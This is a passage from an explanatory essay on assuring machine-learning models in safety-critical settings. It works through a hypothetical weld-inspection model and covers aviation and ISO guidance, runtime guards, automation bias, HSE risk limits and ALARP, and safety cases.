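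The weld-scanning model in the hypothetical plant could be used in three ways. It could rank the scans for analysts, who would still read all 10,000 and could catch its misses. It could clear scans, so that analysts read only the ones it marks. Or it could control a shutdown, reading sensors fixed to the pipes and closing a valve when it detects a growing crack. In that role, a miss would leave a failing pipe under pressure, and a false alarm would stop the plant, perhaps before anyone could intervene.

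Reliance on a model can grow while the model stays the same. When the Ringhals reactors in Sweden first used their screening model, the analysts read all of the data themselves because they didn't trust it. EPRI Journal reports that within several days they were confident that it wasn't missing anything, and at the next outage the plant made full use of it from the start. Some of that confidence was justified, because the model had found every flaw in a blind test. But a few days of agreement with the analysts add little further evidence, because real flaws are rare, and even a model that misses every crack would agree with the analysts on a lid that has none.

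### EASA's levels and its rule for tools

EASA grades AI systems by how much authority the user keeps, where authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user to make a decision | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically, but the user can check every decision and stop every action | Full |
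| 2B | Makes some decisions itself, but the user can still intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A | Acts by itself, and the user can override it when an alert sounds | Limited |
| 3B | Acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

Ranking scans is probably EASA Level 1A, which includes organising information for the user. EASA classifies its own example, a system that detects damage in inspection images, as 1B because an inspector makes the final decision and signs off the work. The automatic shutdown would probably be 3A or 3B, since an operator couldn't check each decision in time. EASA first covered Level 3 in the draft guidance it released in June 2026.

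Clearing scans is harder to classify. An inspector still signs off the inspection, which suggests 1B, but no person has examined the 9,605 scans the model left unmarked. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, and that seems right here. It also warns that inspectors may check less thoroughly where the system shows no defect, so a decision can rely on the model more than the level suggests, even when 1B is correct.

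A rule that EASA set out in a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities comes closer to measuring reliance. It covers when AI tools used by approved aviation organisations need qualification, the formal evidence that people can trust a tool when nobody separately checks its outputs. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but if people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Under a rule like this, the plant might not have to qualify a model that only ranks scans, but it would have to qualify one that clears them.

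### When checking is worth the cost

The exemption is most useful when an output is much easier to check than to produce. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of AI systems that produce plans, software or designs for physical objects. Engineers can often test these outputs with the usual analysis tools or simulators, and if a design passes, it doesn't matter how the AI arrived at it. The check is only as good as the tool, however, and a bad analysis can pass a flawed design, as it did for Sleipner A.

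An analyst can check a mark on a scan by looking at one place, but must read the whole scan to confirm that it shows no crack. A reactor lid has 60 to 80 openings, and EPRI Journal cites an estimate of about 90 minutes to read the data for each, or 90 to 120 hours per lid. If analysts read only the 3 percent that the Ringhals model typically flagged in field trials, and the time falls in proportion, they need about three hours. The computing time is negligible by comparison. *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic et al., 2025) reports software analysis times of 94 and 57 seconds for two test samples.

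Reading an unmarked scan is worth the cost, in money terms, if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the scan contains a crack, d is the chance that the analyst finds it, L is the expected loss from leaving it in service and c is the cost of reading the scan. In the hypothetical plant, five of the 9,605 unmarked welds have cracks, analysts find 92 percent of cracks, and each missed crack has an expected cost of £20,000. Reading one unmarked scan is then worth about £9.60. If it costs £20 of an analyst's time, the plant saves money by trusting the model. But if the model really misses fifteen cracks, reading a scan is worth about £28.70, and the plant should read them all.

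Both values are probably too high, because cracks that the model misses may also be harder for people to find. The larger problem is that the answer depends on the miss rate, which is uncertain. Even if analysts read perfectly, a random sample of 500 unmarked scans has only a 23 percent chance of including a missed crack if there are five, and a 55 percent chance if there are fifteen. A sample with no cracks therefore can't show that the model is good.

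### Bloomfield and Rushby's argument

If nobody can afford to check every output, engineers can try to arrange the system so that a wrong output does no harm. Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI, argue for this approach:

1. The most critical functions need failure rates too low to demonstrate by testing alone.
2. Confidence in a critical component must therefore come from a near-complete understanding of how it works, what could go wrong and how the design prevents it.
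3. Learned components don't permit this understanding, because training finds their behaviour by experiment and stores it in millions or billions of numbers.
4. Engineers can often add simpler, conventional components, called guards, that keep the system safe whatever the learned component does.
5. Trust should therefore rest on the guards, and as little as possible on the learned component.

The first premise is strong for aircraft controls, but it doesn't apply to every model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistical testing might be enough for uses that need only modest confidence. Ranking weld scans could be one such use, since a few hundred cracks are enough to measure the scanner's detection rate.

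The third premise is mostly right. Researchers have linked some concepts to groups of neurons, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this well short of the understanding that assurance requires. Proofs about small neural networks such as ACAS Xu are a partial exception, because they establish particular properties without anyone having to understand the whole network.

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast their view with the "trustworthiness" perspective, which seeks assurance in the learned component itself, as EASA's learning assurance does. They see a spectrum between the two and think many systems will need both. The fourth premise, that a simple guard is possible, mainly determines how far an engineer can move towards their end of the spectrum.

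### How a guard works

The standard design is the Simplex arrangement, which Grosvenor and colleagues trace to a 2001 paper by Sha, and which engineers have since applied to flight control and spacecraft. Suppose a learned controller flies a drone that must stay inside a boundary. With invented figures, the arrangement works like this:

1. The learned controller flies the drone, and a conventional navigation system measures its position and speed ten times a second.
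2. After each measurement, a runtime monitor calculates the drone's stopping distance, by the same formula as for a braking car. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 4 metres per second every second, this is 52 metres, including the 2 metres the drone travels between measurements.
3. The monitor adds 5 metres for possible error in the drone's position.
4. If the boundary is less than 57 metres ahead, the monitor switches control to a simple fallback program, which stops the drone.

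The drone will stay inside its boundary however badly the learned controller performs, as long as the navigation system, monitor, switch and fallback work. An independent checker can therefore concentrate on those four parts and doesn't have to understand the controller.

The monitor's weak point is its allowance for position error. If the allowance is 5 metres but the measured position is wrong by 30, the drone could stop 25 metres outside the boundary even though the monitor followed its rules. A monitor therefore needs reliable data. Conventional navigation can provide it for a drone, but a self-driving car also needs the positions of other people, which usually come from another learned model.

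Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian walking with a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the system repeatedly changed its classification between vehicle, bicycle, "other" and "unknown", so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked the car's planned path against the same information could have approved that path.

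A guard with its own radar and conventional software avoids this dependence but is cruder. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. Braking abruptly for every unidentified object would also make a car unpleasant to ride in, and perhaps dangerous.

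One proposal is to borrow a three-layer design from nuclear plants. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if conditions drift too far, and a shutdown system stops the reactor as a last resort. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety requirement. The limitation system makes shutdowns rarer. In a car, a learned system could drive, a second learned system could correct risky manoeuvres, and a conventional emergency system could provide the final protection.

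This is a good design if the final layer covers every serious hazard. It may do so for a drone inside a boundary or a shuttle on its own track, but nobody has yet shown that it does for a taxi in city traffic. Waymo's crash record suggests that cars that depend on learned perception can still be safer than human drivers, but it can't demonstrate the much lower failure rates that Bloomfield and Rushby have in mind.

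A simple guard can detect a leak from a cracked weld, though it can't detect the crack itself, which is the problem the model was built to solve. Suppose the plant installs moisture sensors that close a valve when they detect a leak, cutting the average cost of a leak from £20 million to £2 million. The expected cost of five missed cracks falls from £100,000 to £10,000, and that of fifteen from £300,000 to £30,000, so the plant relies less on the model even though the model has not improved.

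A model's own confidence score is not a substitute for a guard. Grosvenor and colleagues point out that a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence in conditions that are new to it, and that its confidence score does not account for anything the model itself misses.

### People as the check

In many systems, a person is the only safeguard against the model's errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two ways people fail in this role. They make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem the system didn't flag. Psychologists call the tendency behind both kinds of error "automation bias". Errors of omission are the greater danger when a model clears scans. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that reviewers treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong, even when it reflects only gaps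 in the training data.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. None of these figures is for unaided reading, so some of the gap may exist because right suggestions improved accuracy.

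Other experiments on medical images found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, participants made a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's output. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong. On these figures, the AI improves average accuracy if it is right more than about a quarter of the time, or more than 42 percent of the time for students.

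*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25 percent. In 560 assessments, they switched their answer to match the AI's 67 times, and 38 of these switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one. These 38 errors are about 7 percent of all assessments, but the rate must be higher among cases with wrong advice, because the AI was right in some of the 560. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

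People also ignore good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic work.

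The closest evidence to the weld scanner comes from *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016), in which people checked an automated aid's evaluation of inspection data. They accepted some of the aid's errors and rejected some of its correct results, which made their measurements of defect size less reliable. In a related experiment with two human inspectors, Bertović expected the second to make less effort after hearing that the first was more experienced, but the second performed better.

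The evidence shows that someone who has seen the model's answer is no longer an independent check on it. It doesn't show that people are useless as checkers, or that they would do better without AI. Suppose analysts working unaided miss eight of 100 cracks. When they read every scan in the order the model ranks them, they find 98 percent of the cracks near the top of the list, but only 40 percent of those near the bottom, where they expect nothing. If the model ranks five of the cracks near the bottom, the analysts miss about five in total, which is better than working unaided. If it ranks fifteen there, they miss about eleven, so the human check is weakest when the model is worse than people believe.

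Asking analysts to be more careful may not help much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations from the AI reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but checking the answer for an unmarked scan means doing the whole task.

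A better method, which *Trusting the Tool* also mentions, is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. In the plant, analysts would read all the scans in random order, without scores, and then recheck any scan where the model's result differed from theirs. This would also satisfy EASA's condition of full and independent verification. If the analysts' errors and the model's were statistically independent, together they would miss only 0.4 of the 100 cracks on average, though shared errors would probably raise that figure. The plant would gain a second reader but save no reading time. PNNL, the US laboratory that tested the Box software, also suggests double reading by independent reviewers. Its research was prompted by flaws that examiners at two American nuclear plants had missed in recorded ultrasonic data.

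A plant can also measure its reliance on the model directly. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. The plant could slip 30 recordings of known cracks, all with low scores, into the analysts' work and count how many they find. The count measures how well the human check works if the model only ranks scans. If the model clears scans, the analysts will find none of the 30 because they never open those files.

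## Safe enough for a given use

Even if a plant's managers know how often their weld scanner misses cracks and what would catch the misses, they still have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They could compare that risk with a fixed limit or with the risk of their current method, or ask whether they could reasonably reduce it further. The same model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

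A fixed limit on risk protects each person, however useful the activity is to everyone else. Comparison with current practice is common in transport. The French railway version, GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The British legal test, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), requires an organisation to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

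### HSE's limits

Britain's workplace safety regulator uses fixed limits and ALARP together. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, risks fall into three bands. HSE treats a risk in the top band as unacceptable whatever its benefits. People tolerate risks in the middle band for the sake of some benefit, provided the risks are ALARP. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, though the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies. For deaths, HSE suggests these boundaries:

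| Boundary | Risk per year |
|---|---|
| Upper limit for a worker's risk of death | 1 in 1,000 |
| Upper limit for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable risk of death for either | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Upper limit for an accident at one major site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 |

HSE based the limit for 50 deaths on the risk from industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers had judged that risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE describes all the figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense.

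HSE also says that the upper limits for individuals are rarely the deciding factor, because the risks in most industries are far below them. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,400 construction workers died in accidents at work. A construction firm 20 times as dangerous as the average would still have been just below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Meeting the limit is therefore weak evidence that a firm, or a model, is safe enough.

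Other criteria also have problems when used alone. Comparing only costs and benefits sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. Requiring everyone to use the best available technology ignores cost. In HSE's example, a furniture maker would have to keep the workshop as clean as a medicines factory.

### ALARP and the mine roadway

ALARP comes from a case about a Mr Edwards, who was killed when part of the coal mine roadway he was walking along collapsed. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the National Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been too expensive. The law required mine owners to make the roof and sides of such roads secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that an owner who had failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that securing them was not reasonably practicable.

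The Court of Appeal found for Edwards's widow in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner had a defence only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

HSE interprets this as a deliberate bias towards safety. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company takes a precaution if the benefit exceeds the cost. Under ALARP, it has to take the precaution unless

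cost > k × benefit

where k is the factor at which the disproportion becomes gross. HSE has no formula for k, but thinks it should rise with the risk. In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, the suggested upper value was 10. A company can't plead poverty, because HSE ignores the size and finances of the organisation.

The legal basis is open to dispute. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, published in SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim decided long before the 1974 Act that HSE now enforces. SHP also reports that Lord Mance criticised the gross disproportion test in his lead judgment in a later case, Baker. HSE's guidance for its inspectors still relies on the test.

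Inspectors seldom need to do the arithmetic because they usually compare a company's precautions with recognised good practice, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* describes. A company that wants to do something different must show that its measures are at least as effective. Where a technology is too new to have its own good practice, the company follows existing practice as far as it can, then weighs each further precaution from first principles.

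*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the IET, Britain's main body for electrical engineers, finds no generally agreed good safety practice for AI. A plant operator that adopts a learned model therefore has to make the ALARP argument itself. The report recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is real.

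A plant may eventually have to justify refusing to adopt a complex model. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), who manages functional safety at a sensor manufacturer, expects that if he used AI in a safety system today, people would ask why he had taken the risk. He thinks he might one day have to explain why he hadn't used AI that would have prevented an accident. ALARP allows for this, because HSE accepts that new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable. But HSE also warns its staff not to enforce a standard just because a few employers have adopted it.

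### Ten cracks and one bad weld type

A hypothetical example shows how the three criteria can conflict. A small plant has 1,000 welds spread over ten areas. Ten critical cracks develop each year, one in each area. Inspectors who read every scan miss 10 percent of these cracks. A learned model misses only 5 percent overall, but it does badly on branch welds, where one pipe joins the side of another. All 40 branch welds are in the same area, and the model misses 40 percent of the cracks there.

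| Welds | Critical cracks per year | Average missed by inspectors | Average missed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| All others | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Suppose that each area has one person close enough to be killed by a burst pipe, and that a missed crack has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing that person before the next yearly inspection. With inspectors, each person's risk is 0.1 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 20,000 a year. With the model, the risk falls to 1 in 180,000 for nine people but rises fourfold, to 1 in 5,000, for the person near the branch welds.

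The model passes HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 if that person is a worker, but fails the limit of 1 in 10,000 if the person lives next door. Because the model halves the expected number of deaths, it passes a test of being no worse than current practice if the plant applies the test to the total. It fails if the plant applies the test to each person.

ALARP also requires the plant to consider what else it could do. One option is to let the model clear the other welds and have inspectors read the 40 branch-weld scans. At £20 per scan, this costs £800 a year. It prevents 0.3 missed cracks a year, which is 0.00015 deaths. If the plant values preventing a death at £2 million (HSE used about £1.65 million in 2008), the benefit is £300 a year. The cost is 2.7 times the benefit, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the extra reading. Under ALARP the plant should probably do it, because a ratio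 of 2.7 is hard to call grossly disproportionate, and avoiding damage to the plant from a burst pipe would add to the benefit.

The plant could also have inspectors read the other 960 scans, for £19,200. That would prevent at most 0.1 missed cracks, a benefit of at most £100. The cost is at least 192 times the benefit, so the plant can reasonably refuse. By applying ALARP, the plant uses its inspectors' time on the welds where it does the most good. With the model and inspectors sharing the work, the plant misses 0.2 cracks a year on average, and nobody is worse off than before.

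HSE's guidance supports two approaches to cases like this. Where a precaution moves a risk from some people to others and the hazard stays the same, HSE offsets the added risk against the benefit. By that rule, the 0.3 extra misses in branch welds are subtracted from the 0.8 misses avoided elsewhere. But HSE tells inspectors to consider risks location by location, in case a precaution that costs too much across the whole site is worth taking in one part of it. It also recognises that a low average risk can fall unfairly on particular groups.

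If the plant has no inspectors to spare, someone who cares only about the total could argue for using the model everywhere, since that still saves lives on average. This is a serious argument when the only choice is between the model and the inspectors. But using the model everywhere makes nine people safer while putting all the extra risk on the person near the branch welds. The plant can usually avoid this choice if it knows that the model does worse on those welds. A trial that reported only the 5 percent average would have hidden this. An independent checker should therefore ask for the miss rate on each type of weld and a list of who is near it.

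### Matching the evidence to the use

A plant needs stronger evidence for a model that could kill someone than for one that could only waste an inspector's afternoon. ASME's V&V 40, the standard for models of medical devices, has a method for grading this. It rates a model's influence, meaning how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision. It combines the two into a rating for model risk. Applied to a weld scanner, the method might go like this:

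1. The plant writes down the question the model answers and the decision that depends on it.
2. It rates the influence and the consequence, and combines them.
3. It sets a goal for each kind of evidence, such as checks on the code, the accuracy of the inputs and how closely the tests resemble the real use. The higher the model risk, the more demanding the goals.
4. It collects the evidence and decides whether the model is credible enough. If not, it can collect more evidence or make the decision depend less on the model.

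An engineer might rate four uses of the scanner as follows.

| Use of the model | A leak would wet a floor | A burst could kill someone |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks scans, and inspectors read them all | Low | Medium |
| Clears scans that nobody then reads | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, unlike the expected losses in pounds calculated earlier. Two engineers could disagree about whether a use is medium or high, and V&V 40 leaves them to define the scale and decide how much evidence each rating requires. ASME also wrote it for physics-based simulations. A neural network has no mesh to refine, so the plant would have to drop some of the standard's goals and add others, particularly for training data and labels. The principle still applies, and it helps an independent checker because the plant must state in advance how much evidence it expects to need.

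ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have proposed a different grading for AI in electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down machinery. The grading depends on how each application uses AI. They published it in a 2024 technical report, TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged. The examples in the last column are invented.

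| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | Closes a valve when it detects a growing crack |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make decisions automatically | Reports that a pressure sensor may be faulty |
| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically | Helps to write the valve's control software |
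| B2 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can't make decisions automatically | Helps to write the sensor's diagnostic software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Controls the pressure, and so how often the valve has to close |
| D | Kept separate, so that it can't affect the safety function | Forecasts electricity use on another computer |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes, according to how well engineers can assure it. They can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards, while Class II also needs additional methods. For Class III, nobody yet knows which methods would reduce the risk enough, so the report gives no way to use it at levels A to C. Deep neural networks are likely to be in Class II or III. At levels A to C, a model must also stop learning before it enters service.

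A usage level resembles V&V 40's influence rating but leaves out consequence. A model that closes a drain valve and one that shuts down a reactor would both be at level A1. Engineers have to get the consequence rating from existing safety standards, which set stricter targets where a failure could do more harm.

The scheme doesn't fit weld inspection well, because an inspection isn't an electronic safety system. Even if the plant had valves that closed automatically after a leak, level C would be too lenient for the scanner if people could die before the valves closed. Level C includes AI that provides extra protection and whose failure isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The plant would be depending on the scanner for more than that, although someone could argue for level C because the scanner's misses affect only how often the valves have to act.

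TR 5469 offers information and examples but no requirements, which its successor, TS 22440, is meant to contain. *Artificial intelligence*, a web entry from the German standards institute DIN, still lists Part 1 as a project. Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI that engineers use to design or verify safety functions. BSI, the British standards body, says the document applies to all types of AI and includes specific details on machine learning. Part 3 will give application examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* records that voting and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

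### Starting where failures do little harm

Graded evidence requirements favor starting with uses where a failure would do little harm, since regulators could demand less evidence for them. A plant might use its scanner on drains for a few years before trying it on high-pressure steam pipes.

One objection is that the safety benefit shrinks along with the harm. In the larger invented plant described earlier, the model finds three more cracks than the analysts, which is worth £60,000 per inspection. If the same cracks were in drains, where a leak costs £20,000 instead of £20 million, finding them would be worth £60. The plant would still save the analysts' reading time, but it would postpone nearly all of the safety improvement.

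The cost of delay depends on how much confidence there is in the model. If there is a one in four chance that the model misses fifteen cracks, as in the earlier example, using it untested on the critical pipes saves only £10,000 per inspection on average. Waiting a year or two would then cost little if it settled whether the model misses those cracks.

A record on drains may not settle the question, because it might not transfer to steam pipes. The steel, wall thickness and types of crack may all differ. Analysts may work differently when they know that a missed crack hardly matters. The drains may also provide little information about missed cracks, since the plant has no strong reason to cut open a drain to check the model.

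The two uses can also require very different degrees of confidence. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) stresses that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday assurance methods don't scale up to them.

The National Academies committee says that people in lower-risk industries often accept a demonstration or a testimonial as enough reason to trust a learned model. It considers this generally inconsistent with safety-critical engineering, where makers should show that a system complies before anyone deploys it. The committee wants manufacturers to show that their systems are sufficiently safe before broad use, and suggests review boards like those that approve experiments on people. It also describes regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test AI under supervision while regulators learn what rules they need.

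Under V&V 40's two ratings, model risk is low if the consequence is low, but it can also be low if the model has little influence. The plant therefore has a better starting point than the drains. It could run the scanner on the steam pipes from the first day while inspectors continue to read every scan and make every decision without seeing the scanner's output. The plant would then collect evidence on the right steel, welds and kinds of crack. The Ringhals plant did something close to this when its analysts first read all the data themselves.

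This approach has drawbacks too. The plant saves no reading time during the trial, and it can't count cracks that both the model and the inspectors miss unless it adds specimens with known flaws. The trial also doesn't show how inspectors will behave once they can see the model's marks. But a plant can measure these things later, in steps, on the pipes that matter. Starting with drains is more useful for learning skills that transfer, such as tracking model versions and training staff to report errors.

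### The safety case

By this stage the plant has a risk criterion, a grade for the use, trial results and a set of working procedures. A safety case combines these into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In the process Bloomfield and Rushby describe for aircraft and other critical systems, the safety case comes last and helps the authorities decide whether to let the system operate.

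The University of York's guidance for learned components, AMLAS, sets out how to build the part of a safety case that concerns the model. AMLAS stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI)*, a response to a British government consultation, reports that the York programme's guidance on safety cases is already influencing standards and regulation. AMLAS has six stages, each of which supplies a piece of the argument. For the small plant with branch welds, a fragment might look like this:

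| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model clears no branch welds | Work procedure, and a test that the software rejects branch-weld scans |
| Safety requirements | If the model misses no more than 10 percent of critical cracks in each other type of weld, nobody's risk exceeds 1 in 20,000 a year | Calculation of the chance of a fatal burst, and records of who is near each pipe |
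| Data | The recordings cover every such weld type, steel and wall thickness in the plant | Comparison of the recordings with the plant's pipe records |
| Training | The developer chose a model suited to the requirement | Training records, and results from the alternatives |
| Verification | The finished model meets the 10 percent requirement | Blind trial by an outside laboratory, with separate results for each weld type |
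| Deployment | The model works in the plant as it did in the trial | The same scans run on the installed instrument, and checks on its false alarms |

The requirement depends on the estimate that a missed crack has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone. If the true chance is 1 in 200, a person's risk of death could be 1 in 2,000 a year, five times HSE's limit for the public. The model would still pass every test in the table, because none of them covers the burst calculation.

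Experience in aviation suggests that mistakes of this kind deserve the most attention. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to requirements that didn't address every hazard, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers didn't deal with a fault in a single sensor. For the plant, an hour spent questioning the burst calculation or the list of people near the pipes may be more useful than another hour on the network.

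### When the author wants the answer to be yes

The usual criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them look for confirmation. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 programs, has argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have them look for ways it could be unsafe.

The Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, is the best-known example. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the fleet in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed key dangers. Those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser, failed to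 check the work properly.

One reply to the criticism is to make authors record their doubts, as Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, Assurance 2.0, requires. In this method, a defeater is a reason why a claim might be false. The author writes each defeater into the case next to the claim, and must either answer it with evidence or state that it remains. In the weld example, a doubt about the blind trial might be that the laboratory cut notches into its specimens, and a notch returns more sound than a real crack. The laboratory could answer it by growing real cracks in some specimens and repeating the trial on those. A doubt about the burst calculation might be that nobody has compared it with real bursts. If the plant can't answer that doubt, the managers who approve the model can at least see it in the case.

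Recording doubts helps only if the author includes the awkward ones, and an author who wants approval can list only doubts they have already answered. The other response is independent challenge, in which a reviewer who had no part in the case records their own doubts. A plant could go further and pay the reviewer to argue that the model is unsafe, so that the same bias helps to expose its faults. The Nimrod crash and the Miami footbridge collapse show that appointing an independent adviser is not enough. The reviewer needs the skill and time to find weak claims, and a client who will delay the project if any are found.

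Publishing safety cases more widely would bring in more people to challenge them. Participants at a National Engineering Policy Centre roundtable suggested making safety cases for AI public to benefit developers, users and the public. The centre acknowledges that companies want to protect their intellectual property and might leave out much of the detail. The weld scanner's developer could reasonably keep its network and training recordings secret from competitors. It would have less reason to hide the miss rate for each type of weld, which the person working beside the branch welds most needs to know.

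## Keeping assurance valid as models change

Di Francesco's argument also requires assurance to keep pace with the development of models. Assurance can fall behind because standards lag behind the methods engineers use, because test evidence goes out of date when a developer updates a model, or because there are too few people to do the checking. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, a better standard won't update the test evidence for a plant whose scanner software changed last week.

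### How long a standard takes

In June 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to write an aviation standard for learned models. According to EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's first task was to set out, within six months, its concerns about how existing standards apply to AI. The two organizations published that statement in April 2021 and a taxonomy of terms in December 2024. The draft standard, ED-324, opened for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025).

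The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes extensive comments from the industry and gives a later target of the third quarter of 2026. The committee's web page now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists ED-324 as a draft. Even if the committee meets that date, the standard will have taken seven and a half years. The first issue will not cover models that learn by trial and error, a gap the committee plans to report on by June 2027.

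EASA has also yet to finalise its rules. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on the agency's first AI proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them by September. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the first decisions for 2027 and rules for some other areas, such as aerodromes, for 2028. EASA had planned to consult in early 2026 on how the general rules would apply to particular parts of aviation, but it had not published that proposal by September.

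Aviation standards for conventional systems are also slow to develop, so AI only partly explains the delay. The guidance on airborne electronic hardware dates from 2000, and EUROCAE expects to publish the first revision in 2028. A revision of the standard for qualifying software tools should follow in 2029. EUROCAE has almost 150 standards under development and issued 33 publications in 2025. At that rate, it would need about four and a half years to finish them, even if it started no new ones.

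Some of this time is well spent. Engineers may follow a standard for decades, so a mistake in it could affect many designs. But delay also has drawbacks, as the EU's AI Act shows. The Act's last rules were due to apply by August 2027. In the amending text printed in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), legislators say that late standards and late arrangements for assessing products have made compliance harder than expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Until then, existing product safety laws still apply, but the AI-specific requirements do not.

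A regulator can also approve a single use before any general standard exists, as happened with the screening model at Ringhals. This takes more work, because the applicant and the regulator have to agree on what evidence is enough in each case.

Standards would go out of date more slowly if they specified what the evidence must establish and left the method open. EUROCAE describes an "Abstraction Layer" from EASA and the FAA, a set of criteria that any alternative method of developing software must satisfy. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, mentions a related set called the Overarching Properties, which came from an FAA-sponsored project but aren't official guidance. There are three:

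- **Intent:** the developers have correctly recorded what the product should do.
- **Correctness:** the product does it.
- **Innocuity:** anything else the product does causes no unacceptable harm.

Abstract requirements would apply to a weld scanner whether it used a neural network or some method invented next year, but they are hard to follow. EUROCAE reports that start-ups and smaller companies already struggle to turn the objectives of DO-178C into concrete engineering work. A short, durable standard with separate, frequently revised guidance would probably work better than either alone.

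### What an update does to the evidence

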